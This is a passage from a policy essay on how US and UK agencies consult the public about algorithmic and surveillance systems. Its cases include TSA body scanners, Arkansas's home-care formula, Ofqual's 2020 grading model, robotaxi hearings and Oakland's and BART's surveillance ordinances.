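This reasoning would cover some AI systems better than others. A formula that fixes how much help each claimant receives binds people at least as firmly as a checkpoint does. San Francisco's bus cameras would be a harder case even if the APA applied to cities. Drivers were already forbidden to block bus lanes, and an officer still checks each citation, so the agency could plausibly argue that it was only enforcing an old rule more effectively. A privacy group could reply that software that monitors every street a bus passes is a new intrusion, as the scanners were. The court treated the question as one of degree, so it is hard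 to predict who would win.

### What the scanner consultation changed

EPIC won on procedure, but the judges let TSA keep using the scanners because they feared that removing them would disrupt airport security. They told TSA to act promptly, but it took 20 months to publish a proposal. In July 2015 petitioners went back to court to demand the final rule, in a filing posted online by the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group. By the time the rule appeared, more than four and a half years after the judgment, TSA had about 793 scanners at nearly 157 airports. It estimated the rule's cost at $2.1 billion over ten years, seven of which had already passed.

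Commenters objected that the proposal defined the scanners too broadly, and some asked for privacy safeguards. TSA adopted a narrower definition and required the software that replaces a passenger's image with a generic outline. Both the definition and the software requirement came from a law Congress passed in 2012. Every scanner in use had the software before the comment period closed, so passengers would probably have got this protection without the comments.

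The comments had a clearer effect on TSA's cost-benefit analysis. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in its *Comments to the TSA Regarding the Deployment of AIT* that TSA had failed to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. TSA added a break-even analysis, estimating that the scanners would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack every 5 to 24 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. It also raised its estimate of the delay for a passenger who refused a scan from 80 seconds to 150.

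Passengers ended up worse off on one point. In 2011 the judges wrote that no passenger ever had to go through a scanner, because anyone could choose a pat-down. Under the final rule, which reflected a change in government policy, passengers could only "generally" refuse. Several petitioners challenged the rule, one of them arguing that it was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenges in a few paragraphs in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017). It noted that the proposal had expressly raised the question of opting out, and it deferred to TSA on national security.

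### Home-care hours in Arkansas

States have their own versions of the APA, and disabled people in Arkansas used their state's version to challenge an algorithm that set their hours of home care. Arkansas uses Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to pay for helpers who wash, dress and feed disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to a formula that sorted people into "resource utilization groups" based on their diagnoses and answers to a questionnaire, and gave each group a fixed number of hours.

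The recipients who sued alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of the 2017 judgment, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The harms in Midpage's summary include going without food and staying in soiled clothing.

The Arkansas department did publish a notice of rulemaking for the care programme in late 2015, but according to the recipients the notice did not disclose the new formula. A recipient could have read it without learning that the nurse would no longer decide their hours of care. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court found that the recipients were likely to win on this point and upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen of the county court issued a lasting order barring the department from using the formula until it had "properly promulgated"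 rules for it.

The department adopted an emergency rule within days, without public notice, and argued that the judge's order had created the emergency by leaving no way to assess anyone. Griffen suspended this rule too. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported that he found recipients would probably have lost the chance to comment before the formula cut their hours. He also held the department in contempt of court, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that ruling five to two. The majority accepted that adopting an emergency rule had complied with his order.

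The department then took written comments and held five hearings around the state. Disabled recipients told legislators that the formula had left them with too few hours. The legislators approved the rule without objection, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. On 8 October 2018 Griffen lifted the ban, and the same formula came back into use.

Comments could do little to change the result. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the recipients, argued that nurses could go back to making the decisions, but a federal Medicaid official had told the state that this was not allowed, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In January 2019 the state replaced the formula with an estimate of the minutes each task takes. The change was part of an effort to slow the growth of Medicaid spending, so the comments probably did not cause it.

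The lawsuit protected some people's hours for a time, while the scanner case gave passengers no comparable protection. It may also have made other people wait longer. By October 2018 the department had almost 2,400 applications waiting and more than 2,800 overdue assessments, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

### Why most AI purchases escape

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) applies only to federal agencies. State versions cover state agencies but often leave out cities, and none of these laws covers a private utility such as Avista unless a regulator intervenes. Notice-and-comment requirements therefore don't apply to most of the transit cameras and smart-meter software in American cities, whether or not they would count as rules.

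Federal agencies can also avoid notice and comment in other ways. The APA exempts matters relating to agency management, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts, so an agency can generally buy an AI system without consulting the public. TSA had also bought its scanners under contracts, but the court's decision depended on what passengers had to do at the checkpoint. Many AI systems have no such direct contact with the public. If software tells an agency which tax returns to audit or which workplaces to inspect, the agency can call it internal management, though the people selected may disagree.

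An agency can also describe its software as advisory. If an official makes the final decision, the software doesn't formally bind anyone, and the agency can treat its instructions to staff as guidance. The scanner judgment offers some protection because courts ask whether a policy is binding in practice, and an official who always accepts the software's answer is arguably applying a rule. But a claimant would need records of how often officials disagree with the software to prove this, and the agency may not keep them.

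Someone also has to notice the system and be able to sue. Airline passengers could see the scanners, and the recipients in Arkansas knew that their helpers were coming less often. If software flags a household's benefit claim and delays it, the household may never learn why.

Agencies can invite comments even where the law doesn't require it. The White House budget office, OMB, did so in November 2023 for its draft memo on federal agencies' use of AI, and received 208 submissions in about a month. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) explains how it responded. Commenters worried that agencies' chief AI officers could waive the safeguards too freely, so OMB required the officers to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. OMB refused to cover national security systems because the president's order had reserved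 them for a separate memorandum. The Trump administration kept the duty to publish summaries when it replaced the memo in 2025.

### Narrower use of comment since 2025

The replacement of that memo shows how fragile voluntary consultation is. A January 2025 presidential order gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo, which left little time for another round of comments.

The Department of Health and Human Services went further on 3 March 2025, when a notice in the *Federal Register* ended its 1971 policy of voluntarily taking comments on matters relating to grants, benefits and contracts, which the APA exempts. The department now uses the exemption unless another law requires comment. The law governing Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older Americans, often does. The change weakens public consultation on AI in the areas where algorithms are most likely to decide what people receive. It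 would not have affected the Arkansas case, which rested on state law.

A presidential memorandum of 9 April 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, told agencies to repeal regulations that conflict with recent Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without public comment where the good-cause exception allows. The rationale is that consulting the public on whether to keep an unlawful rule is pointless. But the agency itself initially decides which rules are unlawful, and people who disagree have to persuade a court after the repeal.

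### England's exam grades

In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, consulted the public on a statistical model before using it. The government had cancelled the summer's exams because of COVID-19. Schools would instead submit a grade for each student and rank the students in each subject. Exam boards would then adjust the grades with a model that drew on each school's past results.

Ofqual received 12,623 replies to 42 questions between 15 and 29 April, according to its analysis, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020). Nearly nine in ten came from individuals, mostly parents and teachers, and 1,939 came from students. For most questions, respondents chose from a five-point scale of agreement and could add comments. The results and decisions below come from the document that Ofqual published alongside the analysis in May.

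| Ofqual's proposal | Agreed | Disagreed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's aims, such as giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved | 89% | 5% | Adopted, in a different order |
| Emphasise a school's past results over the grades it submitted | 54% | 33% | Adopted where it would improve accuracy |
| Ignore whether a school's results had been rising or falling | 45% | 27% | Adopted |
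| No student appeals against the grade a school submitted | 44% | 40% | Adopted |
| No appeals against the way a school reached its grades | 38% | 45% | Adopted |
| Appeals to exam boards from schools only | 47% | 42% | Adopted, with a way to challenge a school's refusal to appeal |

Ofqual adopted every proposal in the table, including one that more people opposed than supported. It gave reasons, as a good consultation requires. It argued, for example, that nobody could fairly review a teacher's judgement when students had sat no common exam.

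The comments contained clear warnings. One teacher feared that students who would have excelled would get lower grades because earlier students at their school had done poorly. A teachers' group pointed out that fast-improving schools often served deprived communities. *Awarding grades at GCSE and A level* (2025), a response apparently from a chain of state schools and later published by the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, used Ofqual's own data to show how much results vary. In English Language GCSE, an exam that students take at about 16, the share of students with at least a grade 4 had stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the previous year's in only about a third of schools. The response argued that no model could distinguish a school that had really improved from one whose teachers had been generous. It asked Ofqual to publish the model in due course and explain how it would have changed earlier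 years' results.

Ofqual conceded that its model could not reflect students who did better than the statistics predicted. It said these students could sit an exam in the autumn, although the schools' response had already pointed out that this would be too late for many university places.

The results came out in August. The Independent's *A-level exam chaos* reported that the model had lowered tens of thousands of A-level results, on which university places depend, and appeared to penalise bright students at disadvantaged schools in particular. After a public outcry, the authorities replaced the calculated grades with ones based on what schools had submitted. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar models and did the same.

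The questions were part of the problem. Ofqual asked whether its approach was "likely to be fairest for all students", which prompts people to think about students in general. The closed questions on the model did not ask how many students it would be acceptable to mark down wrongly. Dennis Sherwood, a consultant who had long criticised the unreliability of exam grades, read the proposals in April and called them wise. In *This year's school grades*, he accepted that some students would lose out, calling this "an unfortunate, but necessary, price to pay". Such losses are probably easier to accept in April than in August, when a particular student has lost a place at medical school.

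Ofqual could not have told people how many students would lose out, because it was still testing the model when it announced its decisions. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, found that the regulators had not published their full methods before results day. They were short of time, did not want to make students anxious, and feared that teachers would change their grades in response. When the regulators tested public opinion, they mostly asked about how grades would be calculated rather than how the calculation would affect individuals. Their checks showed that gaps between groups of students did not widen, but few people looked at individual results before publication.

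The following January, when the government again had to replace exams, Ofqual and the education department received 100,597 responses to a new consultation, according to Ofqual (2021). By then the education secretary had promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

### Whether models should be rules

Some legal scholars want agencies to treat the policy choices inside software as rules. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that programmers change a policy when they turn it into code, and that computers apply even flexible guidance as if it were binding. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had written hundreds of incorrect rules. One remedy she proposed was a review board through which the public could comment on a system's design and testing.

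Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger reached a similar view of purchased AI in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). What a model should aim for and which errors matter most are policy choices, and when an agency simply buys the model, the vendor makes them. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make these choices through a process with public participation and published reasons. In San Francisco, that would have meant taking comments on the cameras' permitted error rate, but not on the vendor's code, before the agency asked for bids.

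Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were less worried in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), which argued that agencies could use machine learning within existing administrative law. Another objection is that a duty to consult on formulas could make agencies avoid writing anything down. Arkansas nurses' judgements never went through public comment, and a recipient would have struggled to show that a nurse had applied the wrong standard. A published formula is easier to challenge, but a mistake in it affects everyone in the programme rather than one nurse's patients.

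The most common complaint about notice-and-comment is delay, which gets worse if an agency must consult again each time it retrains a model. Publishing a model can also help people cheat, which is a reasonable concern for fraud detection but a much weaker one for systems that allocate home-care hours.

The exam case raises a harder problem, because the Gunning principles conflict when applied to a model. An agency has no results to show at the formative stage, and by the time it has results, it has usually settled the design. Two rounds of comment would help, one on the aims and one on test results that show who would gain and who would lose. Ofqual had only weeks, so a second round might have been impossible. A transit agency has more time. San Francisco plans to try its cameras on two buses before deciding whether to equip 210 more. It could publish the error figures from the trial and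 take written comments on them before it decides.

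## Public hearings

A public hearing is easier for an agency to complete than a written consultation. Officials have to let people speak, but they usually do not have to answer them or explain a decision that goes against their views. A hearing does let residents address the decision-makers in front of reporters and other residents, though the value of this depends a good deal on who attends.

### Open comment and formal testimony

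At a city council, residents sign up or queue to speak during open comment, and each gets a minute or two. The council publishes an agenda beforehand. San Francisco's Planning Commission, which rules on building projects, has a similar process. Under SF Planning's *Procedures & Regulations*, anyone at a hearing may comment on any scheduled action item, within a time limit. A California law, the Brown Act, protects the right to comment, though a 2022 amendment lets the official in charge remove people who disrupt a meeting, according to Sebastopol Times' *More than you'd like to know about Zoombombing*.

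Open comment works less well for an AI contract than for a question on which people already have a view. A resident who wants to know how often a camera makes errors may use up their two minutes of speaking time asking, and get no reply.

Transit boards take public comment at their ordinary meetings. San Francisco's board did so at the meeting where it approved the request for bus cameras on its consent calendar. Boards also hold separate hearings on fares and service cuts. In March 2025 the board of Pittsburgh Regional Transit voted to open a comment period on a plan to cut bus and rail service by 35 per cent and raise fares by 9 per cent. The period ran from 31 March to 18 June and included three public hearings. People could also comment online, by post, by voicemail or at the agency's downtown service centre.

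A state utility commission may hold two kinds of hearing in the same case. At a public session, customers give their views. At an evidentiary hearing, only recognised parties take part, typically the utility, the commission's staff, a consumer advocate and anyone else the commission allows to intervene. Parties can demand documents, file expert testimony under oath and cross-examine the utility's witnesses. The commission generally has to base its decision on that evidence, and a party that loses can appeal. Customers' remarks at a public session usually do not count as evidence, although a commissioner may look more closely at an issue because of them.

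The difference would matter a lot in a case about AI. If Avista's customers objected to the software that estimates their appliance use, a customer could say at a public session that it felt intrusive, while a party could request the vendor's contract and the error rates and question a manager under oath about which employees see the results. Becoming a party takes a lawyer or a lot of patience, so most of those who do it are consumer advocates and other organised groups. An individual can sometimes get in by filing a formal complaint, as the Kentucky customer did over smart-meter fees.

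### Who speaks

The best evidence on who comes to hearings is about housing. Massachusetts requires public bodies to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record the name and address of everyone who speaks. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2018) used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017. The study coded every comment on a proposal to build more than one home, and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

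| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections voted in, 2010–2016 | 50.2% | 27.2% |

Democrats and Republicans spoke at the same rates. The comparison included only registered voters, so the gap between the speakers and all residents is probably wider than the table shows.

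The voter file does not record home ownership, so the researchers looked up property records for one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39 per cent of its population but only 22 per cent of the 85 people who spoke. Homeowners' share of the speakers was about 1.28 times their share of the town, while renters' was about 0.56 times theirs, so a homeowner was about 2.3 times as likely to speak as a renter. This figure is rough because it is based on about 19 renters who spoke in a single town.

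Speakers' views also differed from those of voters. Of the comments, 63 per cent opposed the proposed housing, 14.6 per cent supported it and the rest were neutral. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56 per cent of voters in these towns chose to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. The comparison isn't exact, since someone can favour affordable housing and still dislike a particular block of flats, but the gap is very large. Age does not explain it, because older people were more likely to speak but, among speakers, no more likely to object. Einstein and colleagues think the reason is that neighbours face the drawbacks of a new building, such as traffic and parking, while many of the people who would live in it have not yet moved to the town.

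Council meetings seem to attract more repeat speakers than housing hearings do. The Harvard Crimson (2025) analysed 5,578 comments made to the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and found that they came from 2,561 people, about 0.22 per cent of residents a year. The most frequent 5 per cent of speakers made almost 40 per cent of the comments. In the housing study, 83 per cent of speakers appeared at just one meeting. Perhaps a building project draws neighbours who never come back, while a council agenda with forty items mostly interests people who follow the council. An AI purchase is more likely to be an item on such an agenda than to have its own hearing.

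### Whether speaking changes the decision

*Stacking the Deck* (2022), by the pro-housing campaign group California YIMBY, summarizes an early version of political scientist Alexander Sahn's study of San Francisco planning hearings. That version covered 963 hearings and 9,701 agenda items between 1998 and 2022. Commenters were on average 21 years older than the median resident. People who lived near a project were more likely to comment on it, and their comments tended to be negative.

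Sahn also found that projects with more favourable comments were more likely to win approval. The commission's decisions matched the views of white commenters and neighbourhood groups more closely than those of other racial and interest groups. California YIMBY's *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024), which summarises a later version of the study with about 42,500 comments, says that the study does not establish that comments influenced decisions. A badly designed building would attract complaints, but the commission might have rejected it without them.

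Einstein and colleagues have better evidence that speaking at hearings changes decisions, but from only two cities, which they chose partly for their unusually detailed minutes. In Cambridge, neighbours objected to turning an abandoned warehouse into four homes. Planning board members cited the neighbours' concerns and asked for studies of parking and ground conditions. Three months later the developer returned with a plan for three homes, each with twice as much parking. In Worcester, a former industrial city, neighbours opposed a plan for 36 flats. The developer cut it to 24, the neighbours still objected, and the developer withdrew. So speaking can change a decision, though two cases can't show how often. A planning board member elsewhere told the researchers that opposition rarely led her to refuse a project but made her "slow it down a lot".

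It is less clear why officials listen to such an unrepresentative group. Sahn and Tyler Simko suggest in *Public Commenting and Accountability* that commenters may be among the few voters who know enough to hold politicians to account at elections. If so, a council member who listens to regular commenters may be acting sensibly, but people who never come still have less influence.

Researchers have paid much less attention to transit and utility hearings. In the Pittsburgh consultation, the agency received 4,830 comments, and fewer than 2 per cent of them supported the cuts. More than 80 people signed up to speak at the last hearing, and Pittsburgh City Paper reported testimony from riders, local officials and hospitals. But the agency had proposed the cuts because it was about $100 million short for the coming year. Riders could describe the harm convincingly, but their testimony gave the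 board no way to pay for the buses. At most, it could help persuade the state to provide the money.

### How far the housing evidence applies to AI

The findings about who attends hearings probably apply fairly well to hearings on AI. People who have the time and confidence to address a planning board can address a transit board too. The people most affected by benefits software may be even less likely to attend than renters, because many are ill or can't leave work. In Arkansas, disabled people did speak at the hearings on the home-care formula, but they had the support of a legal aid office and had already won in court.

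The findings about what speakers want apply less well to AI systems. Housing opponents come because a building will change their own street, and Massachusetts requires towns to mail a notice to the owners next door. An AI system rarely affects one small group of people this directly. San Francisco's bus cameras will film people all over the city, each of whom loses a little privacy, and each rider may get a slightly faster bus. Hardly anyone has a strong enough interest to give up an afternoon for a hearing. The theory behind the housing study predicts low attendance for such a system rather than opposition, and no speaker mentioned the cameras when San Francisco's board authorised the request for bids.

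Speakers may also have less influence over a transit board than over a planning board. A planning board can reduce the size of a proposed building, and a developer who has not started work can redraw it, but a transit board voting on a finished contract can do little except approve or refuse it. For speakers to win concessions like those the Cambridge neighbours won, such as a shorter period for keeping footage, the agency needs to hold the hearing before it asks for bids.

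*Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) cautions that meetings on subjects such as policing and education may attract a different public than housing meetings do. Some AI systems are closer to policing than to housing. People who distrust the police, for example, have a strong reason to attend a hearing on a police camera network.

### California's robotaxi vote

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are the AI system most likely to draw a large crowd to a public hearing, because they threaten the income of a large, identifiable group of workers and anyone on the street can see them.

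California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run cars without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers, with no vote for cities. In 2023, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, were already running driverless cars in San Francisco. Cruise could charge for rides only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. in certain areas, and Waymo could charge only if a driver was in the car, according to Local News Matters (2023). Both asked the commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

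The commission used a shorter procedure than the evidentiary hearing. Its staff drafted a resolution for each company, interested groups sent written comments, and nobody cross-examined the companies' engineers. After postponing the vote twice, the commissioners met on 10 August 2023 and heard six and a half hours of public comment. BNN Bloomberg reported that one supporter, a San Francisco resident, said human drivers endangered his family and that Cruise's cars could be trusted to follow the rules. Many opponents worried about the jobs of ride-hailing and delivery drivers, and others about safety and who would be accountable for the cars. The city's transport and safety agencies had also opposed the expansion, according to Reuters' *California agency approves San Francisco robotaxi expansion amid heavy opposition* (2023).

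The commission approved both requests by three votes to one. One of the three, John Reynolds, had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself (Mission Local, 2023). The commission's president, Alice Reynolds, said that it had to decide on "data and evidence" and within its authority. That principle is reasonable, but it left little room for the day's public comments. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposed the expansion, complained that the official record left out many reported safety problems. Residents could describe such problems at the microphone but could not submit them as evidence. The city, which had lawyers, filed motions to suspend both approvals (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023).

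Cruise soon lost its approval. Eight days after the vote, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided. On 2 October another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The dispute was partly over whether Cruise had shown officials the video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

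The opponents were right about Cruise, but that does not show the commission should have followed their advice. Most of them had also opposed Waymo, which kept its permit and now has a good safety record. Nobody who spoke in August could have known how Cruise's software would behave with a person under the car. The companies held most of the evidence that would have distinguished Cruise from Waymo, and two-minute public comments could not draw it out. Cross-examination might have worked better, though perhaps not for predicting the accident.

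### Robotaxis in other cities

Minneapolis held a hearing before robotaxi service began. Waymo was testing there in 2026, and neither the city nor the state had rules specific to driverless taxis. Some council members thought the lack of rules made the taxis legal, while a state senator drafting legislation thought it made them illegal. The council considered an ordinance that would require a licensed driver, paid by the company, in the driver's seat of every autonomous vehicle.

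At the hearing on 22 September, several Uber and Lyft drivers said they feared losing their jobs, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said drivers sometimes cancelled his rides suddenly and that he might choose a driverless car instead. Other residents disagreed about whether driverless cars are safe, and one said her Tesla had once tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch.

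The discussion was better than the housing studies would suggest. People who stood to gain came as well as people who stood to lose, and Salisbury told the council something that a safety report might well have left out. There is little sign that the discussion affected the decision, though. According to the timeline in Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), the council adopted the ordinance on 1 October by seven votes to six, before it had received a report that staff were preparing on safety and job losses. The mayor vetoed the ordinance the next day. On 15 October, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed. The ordinance's backers said that they would try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

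St. Paul is working in the opposite order. Its council president proposed that the planning commission study autonomous vehicles first and then suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and workers, MPR News reported in *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026). Residents who speak after the study will be able to respond to its findings, but driverless taxis may arrive before the city has rules for them.

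Boston's city council held hearings in 2025 on robotaxis and on a proposal to require a human safety operator in each vehicle. The debate has continued in the area. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that several groups warned a Transportation Committee about economic and safety risks in October 2026, as drivers' unions rallied against Waymo. In July, the council in Washington, DC, considered whether to allow robotaxis at all. In San Diego, where the state makes that decision, the council called for more safeguards in September after robotaxis elsewhere had obstructed emergency crews.

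New York has kept driverless taxis out without needing a public hearing and vote. In 2025 the city gave Waymo a six-month permit to test its cars. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo was operating in ten other American cities, but opposition from the mayor, the taxi industry and unions had blocked it in New York. Residents who wanted the service had no obvious opportunity to say so.

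Officials in New York also heard poor evidence for a while. In July a Hunter College research team, led by a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo pointed out serious flaws, and the team withdrew the report. Nessen (2026) writes in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that the corrected version found Waymo's cars had 62 per cent fewer crashes with an injury and 87 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. Anyone who had based their testimony on the first version would have been badly wrong through no fault of their own.

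Tesla began driving its Cybercabs around New York without telling the city's transport department. The cars had a steering wheel and a person behind it, so the department treated the software as "supervised" and said that Tesla needed no permit (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). An approval process that depends on how a company classifies its software can miss a system that looks to pedestrians much like one that needs a permit.

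### Attempts to bring in other people

The usual response to unrepresentative hearings is to make them easier to attend. TransitCenter's *Who Rules Transit* (2022), a report by a transit research and advocacy group, criticises agencies for ignoring irregular working hours and childcare when they plan consultations. New York's transit authority, the MTA, seems to have considered these constraints when it consulted on its 2025 fare changes. It held three hearings, two of them in the evening, and people could join in person or remotely. Staff also held sessions at railway stations, mostly in the late afternoon, and at shopping centres. These arrangements must be more convenient for riders than a weekday morning at headquarters. To learn whether the arrangements brought in different riders, the MTA would need records of who spoke, like those of the Massachusetts towns.

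The evidence on remote sessions is much better. When the COVID-19 pandemic moved Massachusetts planning meetings online in 2020, Einstein, Glick and colleagues repeated their study in the same towns, matching 798 speakers from March to September to the voter file. Compared with voters in general, the share of speakers was 13 percentage points higher for white people, 22 points higher for people over 50 and 25 points higher for homeowners. Only 13 per cent of comments supported new housing, compared with about 14 per cent in person. They concluded that practical barriers are not the main reason some people don't speak, and that more convenient meetings will draw similar speakers and comments without an effort to mobilise those people.

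The pandemic fell hardest on renters and on Black and Hispanic residents, who may have had less time than usual for planning meetings, and online meetings were no shorter. Remote access can matter a great deal to a few people, such as wheelchair users or parents with babies, without changing the averages. But San José stopped taking spoken comments by video in February 2024 after repeated interruptions, some with hate speech. The San José Peace and Justice Center argued in *SJ City Council Should Not Ban Public Input via Zoom* that the city should have found quicker ways to cut off the offenders.

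Translation seems to have had little testing. An interpreter helps people who already know about the hearing, but finding out about it may be the harder part for someone who does not read English. Paying speakers is rarer still. Since anyone may speak at an open hearing, paying everyone who does would be expensive and would attract people with nothing to say. Payment makes more sense for a small group the agency has selected, or for groups that do the work of a formal party, which California's utility commission can compensate.

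Targeted outreach looks more promising, partly because present practice is so poor. Einstein and colleagues point out that many Massachusetts towns send hearing notices to the owners of nearby property, so tenants may never hear of the project. Writing to tenants as well would cost little more than the postage. Outreach that is too general can backfire, though. *Still Muted* cites research on election campaigns which found that get-out-the-vote drives can widen the turnout gap between rich and poor unless they specifically target poorer voters.

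Agencies that deploy AI often know whom to contact. A benefits office has the address of every claimant whose payments its software will calculate. A transit agency can post notices inside the buses that will carry the cameras, with the hearing date and a number to text for people who can't attend. Many people who would never speak at a hearing will write a short comment if asked. In Pittsburgh, about 82 per cent of the comments came through an online form.

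## Votes by elected councils before a system is bought or used

A surveillance-technology ordinance gives a public hearing more weight because residents can read about the system beforehand and the city department can't go ahead with it unless the elected council votes in favour.

### The steps in Oakland

Oakland, California, has one of the more detailed ordinances. The city adopted it in 2018 and revised it through the City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

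1. Before staff apply for a grant or invite proposals for new surveillance technology, they notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of volunteers, who puts the matter on the agenda of its next meeting.
2. Staff write a surveillance impact report and a use policy, and make both public. The impact report covers how the technology works, what it costs, what data it collects, how it might harm civil liberties, which alternatives staff considered and how it has performed elsewhere, including any failures. The use policy sets out who may use the system and for what, how long the city keeps the data and who else may see them. It is legally enforceable.
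3. The commission discusses both documents at a public meeting and recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it has made no recommendation after 90 days, staff may go to the council without one.
4. The council considers the recommendation and votes at a public meeting. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the community would gain more than it lost, that the plan protects people's rights and liberties, and that nothing cheaper or less intrusive would work as well.
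5. Every year, staff report on how they used the technology, with whom they shared data, what complaints and breaches occurred, what it cost and whether it worked. The commission comments, and the council looks again at the costs and benefits. If it reverses its earlier finding, the city must stop using the technology.

The first step comes before the city asks for bids. San Francisco's transit board approved its bus cameras at this stage, on the consent calendar. The requirement to discuss alternatives is weaker than it looks, because staff need to list only those they considered, and San Francisco's staff had considered one. But a resident who thought that more parking officers would do the job could propose that to the council, which must make a finding about alternatives before it can approve the system.

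A council majority that wants a system can always make the findings, and a court would probably be reluctant to overturn them. The rest of the ordinance is easier to enforce. Anyone may sue the city over a violation, and anyone the city surveils unlawfully can recover at least $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater. If the city loses, it pays the other side's legal fees. Confidentiality clauses that conflict with the ordinance are void, so a vendor can't use one to keep a contract secret. The federal memos on AI give the public none of these rights.

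Oakland bans some technologies instead of putting their use to a vote. City staff may not use facial recognition or other remote biometric identification, or software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

### Which places and which systems

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a national campaign group, promotes a model version of these laws called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. *Protect our Privacy* (ACLU of Georgia, 2026) counted 26 jurisdictions with such a law in early December 2026, home to nearly 18 million people. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a count of 25 by 2021. If the two counts use the same definition, adoption has almost stalled since then, although Austin, Texas, passed an ordinance in April 2026. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL,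 most of the laws require an impact report and a use policy, and nearly all require approval by an elected body.

Council votes cover only part of the AI in shared infrastructure. Oakland's definition includes any software or device that collects or analyses information linkable to an individual or group, and it treats licence-plate data as identifying people. Cameras like those on San Francisco's buses would probably count, unless the city fit them into an exemption for parking-ticket devices. A model that balances pressure in a water main would not count. Read literally, the definition might include a formula for home-care hours, but nearly all its examples concern watching people or forecasting crime.

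A council can bind its own departments but not a private utility such as Avista. Austin owns its electricity company, so software that analysed household meter readings there might need a council vote. Austin's departments also need a vote before they use an existing system for a new purpose or share the system's data with another agency, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers* (2026).

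### BART, a transit agency with its own ordinance

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system that serves San Francisco and Oakland, adopted a surveillance ordinance in September 2018. BART describes itself as the first transit district in the country to do so. Staff must post an impact report and a proposed use policy before the elected board of directors considers a proposed surveillance technology.

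The ordinance, which BART director Bevan Dufty called "an act of contrition", followed a dispute about licence-plate readers. Activists told the board that BART's cameras had sent 57,000 scans to a database that federal immigration agents might be able to search, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Bay Area Transit Board OKs New Regulations for Surveillance Tech* (2018). An official replied he had no information that anyone had shared the data with the immigration agency. Several directors wanted a policy, which would have been easier to set aside, but the majority chose a binding law.

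As a concession to management, BART staff may test new equipment for 60 days before it goes to the board. The general manager had asked for 90, arguing that all new technology works badly at first. A short test gives directors results to judge, but riders would be under surveillance before the board had voted. Smart Cities Dive also reported that the ordinance exempted technology BART already had.

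The board has since considered much more than police equipment. BART's list includes its mobile apps, the use of riders' data for research, a trip-verification system and an application that helps staff assist people in crisis. The agenda for one meeting in March 2024 included six projects, most of them cameras for station works. The board also unanimously approved a policy for plate readers in station car parks, the subject that had caused the earlier trouble. Piedmont Exedra's *BART Board approves policy governing use of license plate readers* describes an aborted attempt in 2016. One director complained that approval had taken too long.

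BART is the closest existing model for San Francisco's bus cameras because its elected board votes on ordinary transit technology after the public has had a chance to read about it. The list does not show how many people read the documents or whether any comment changed a document.

### San Diego's first camera network

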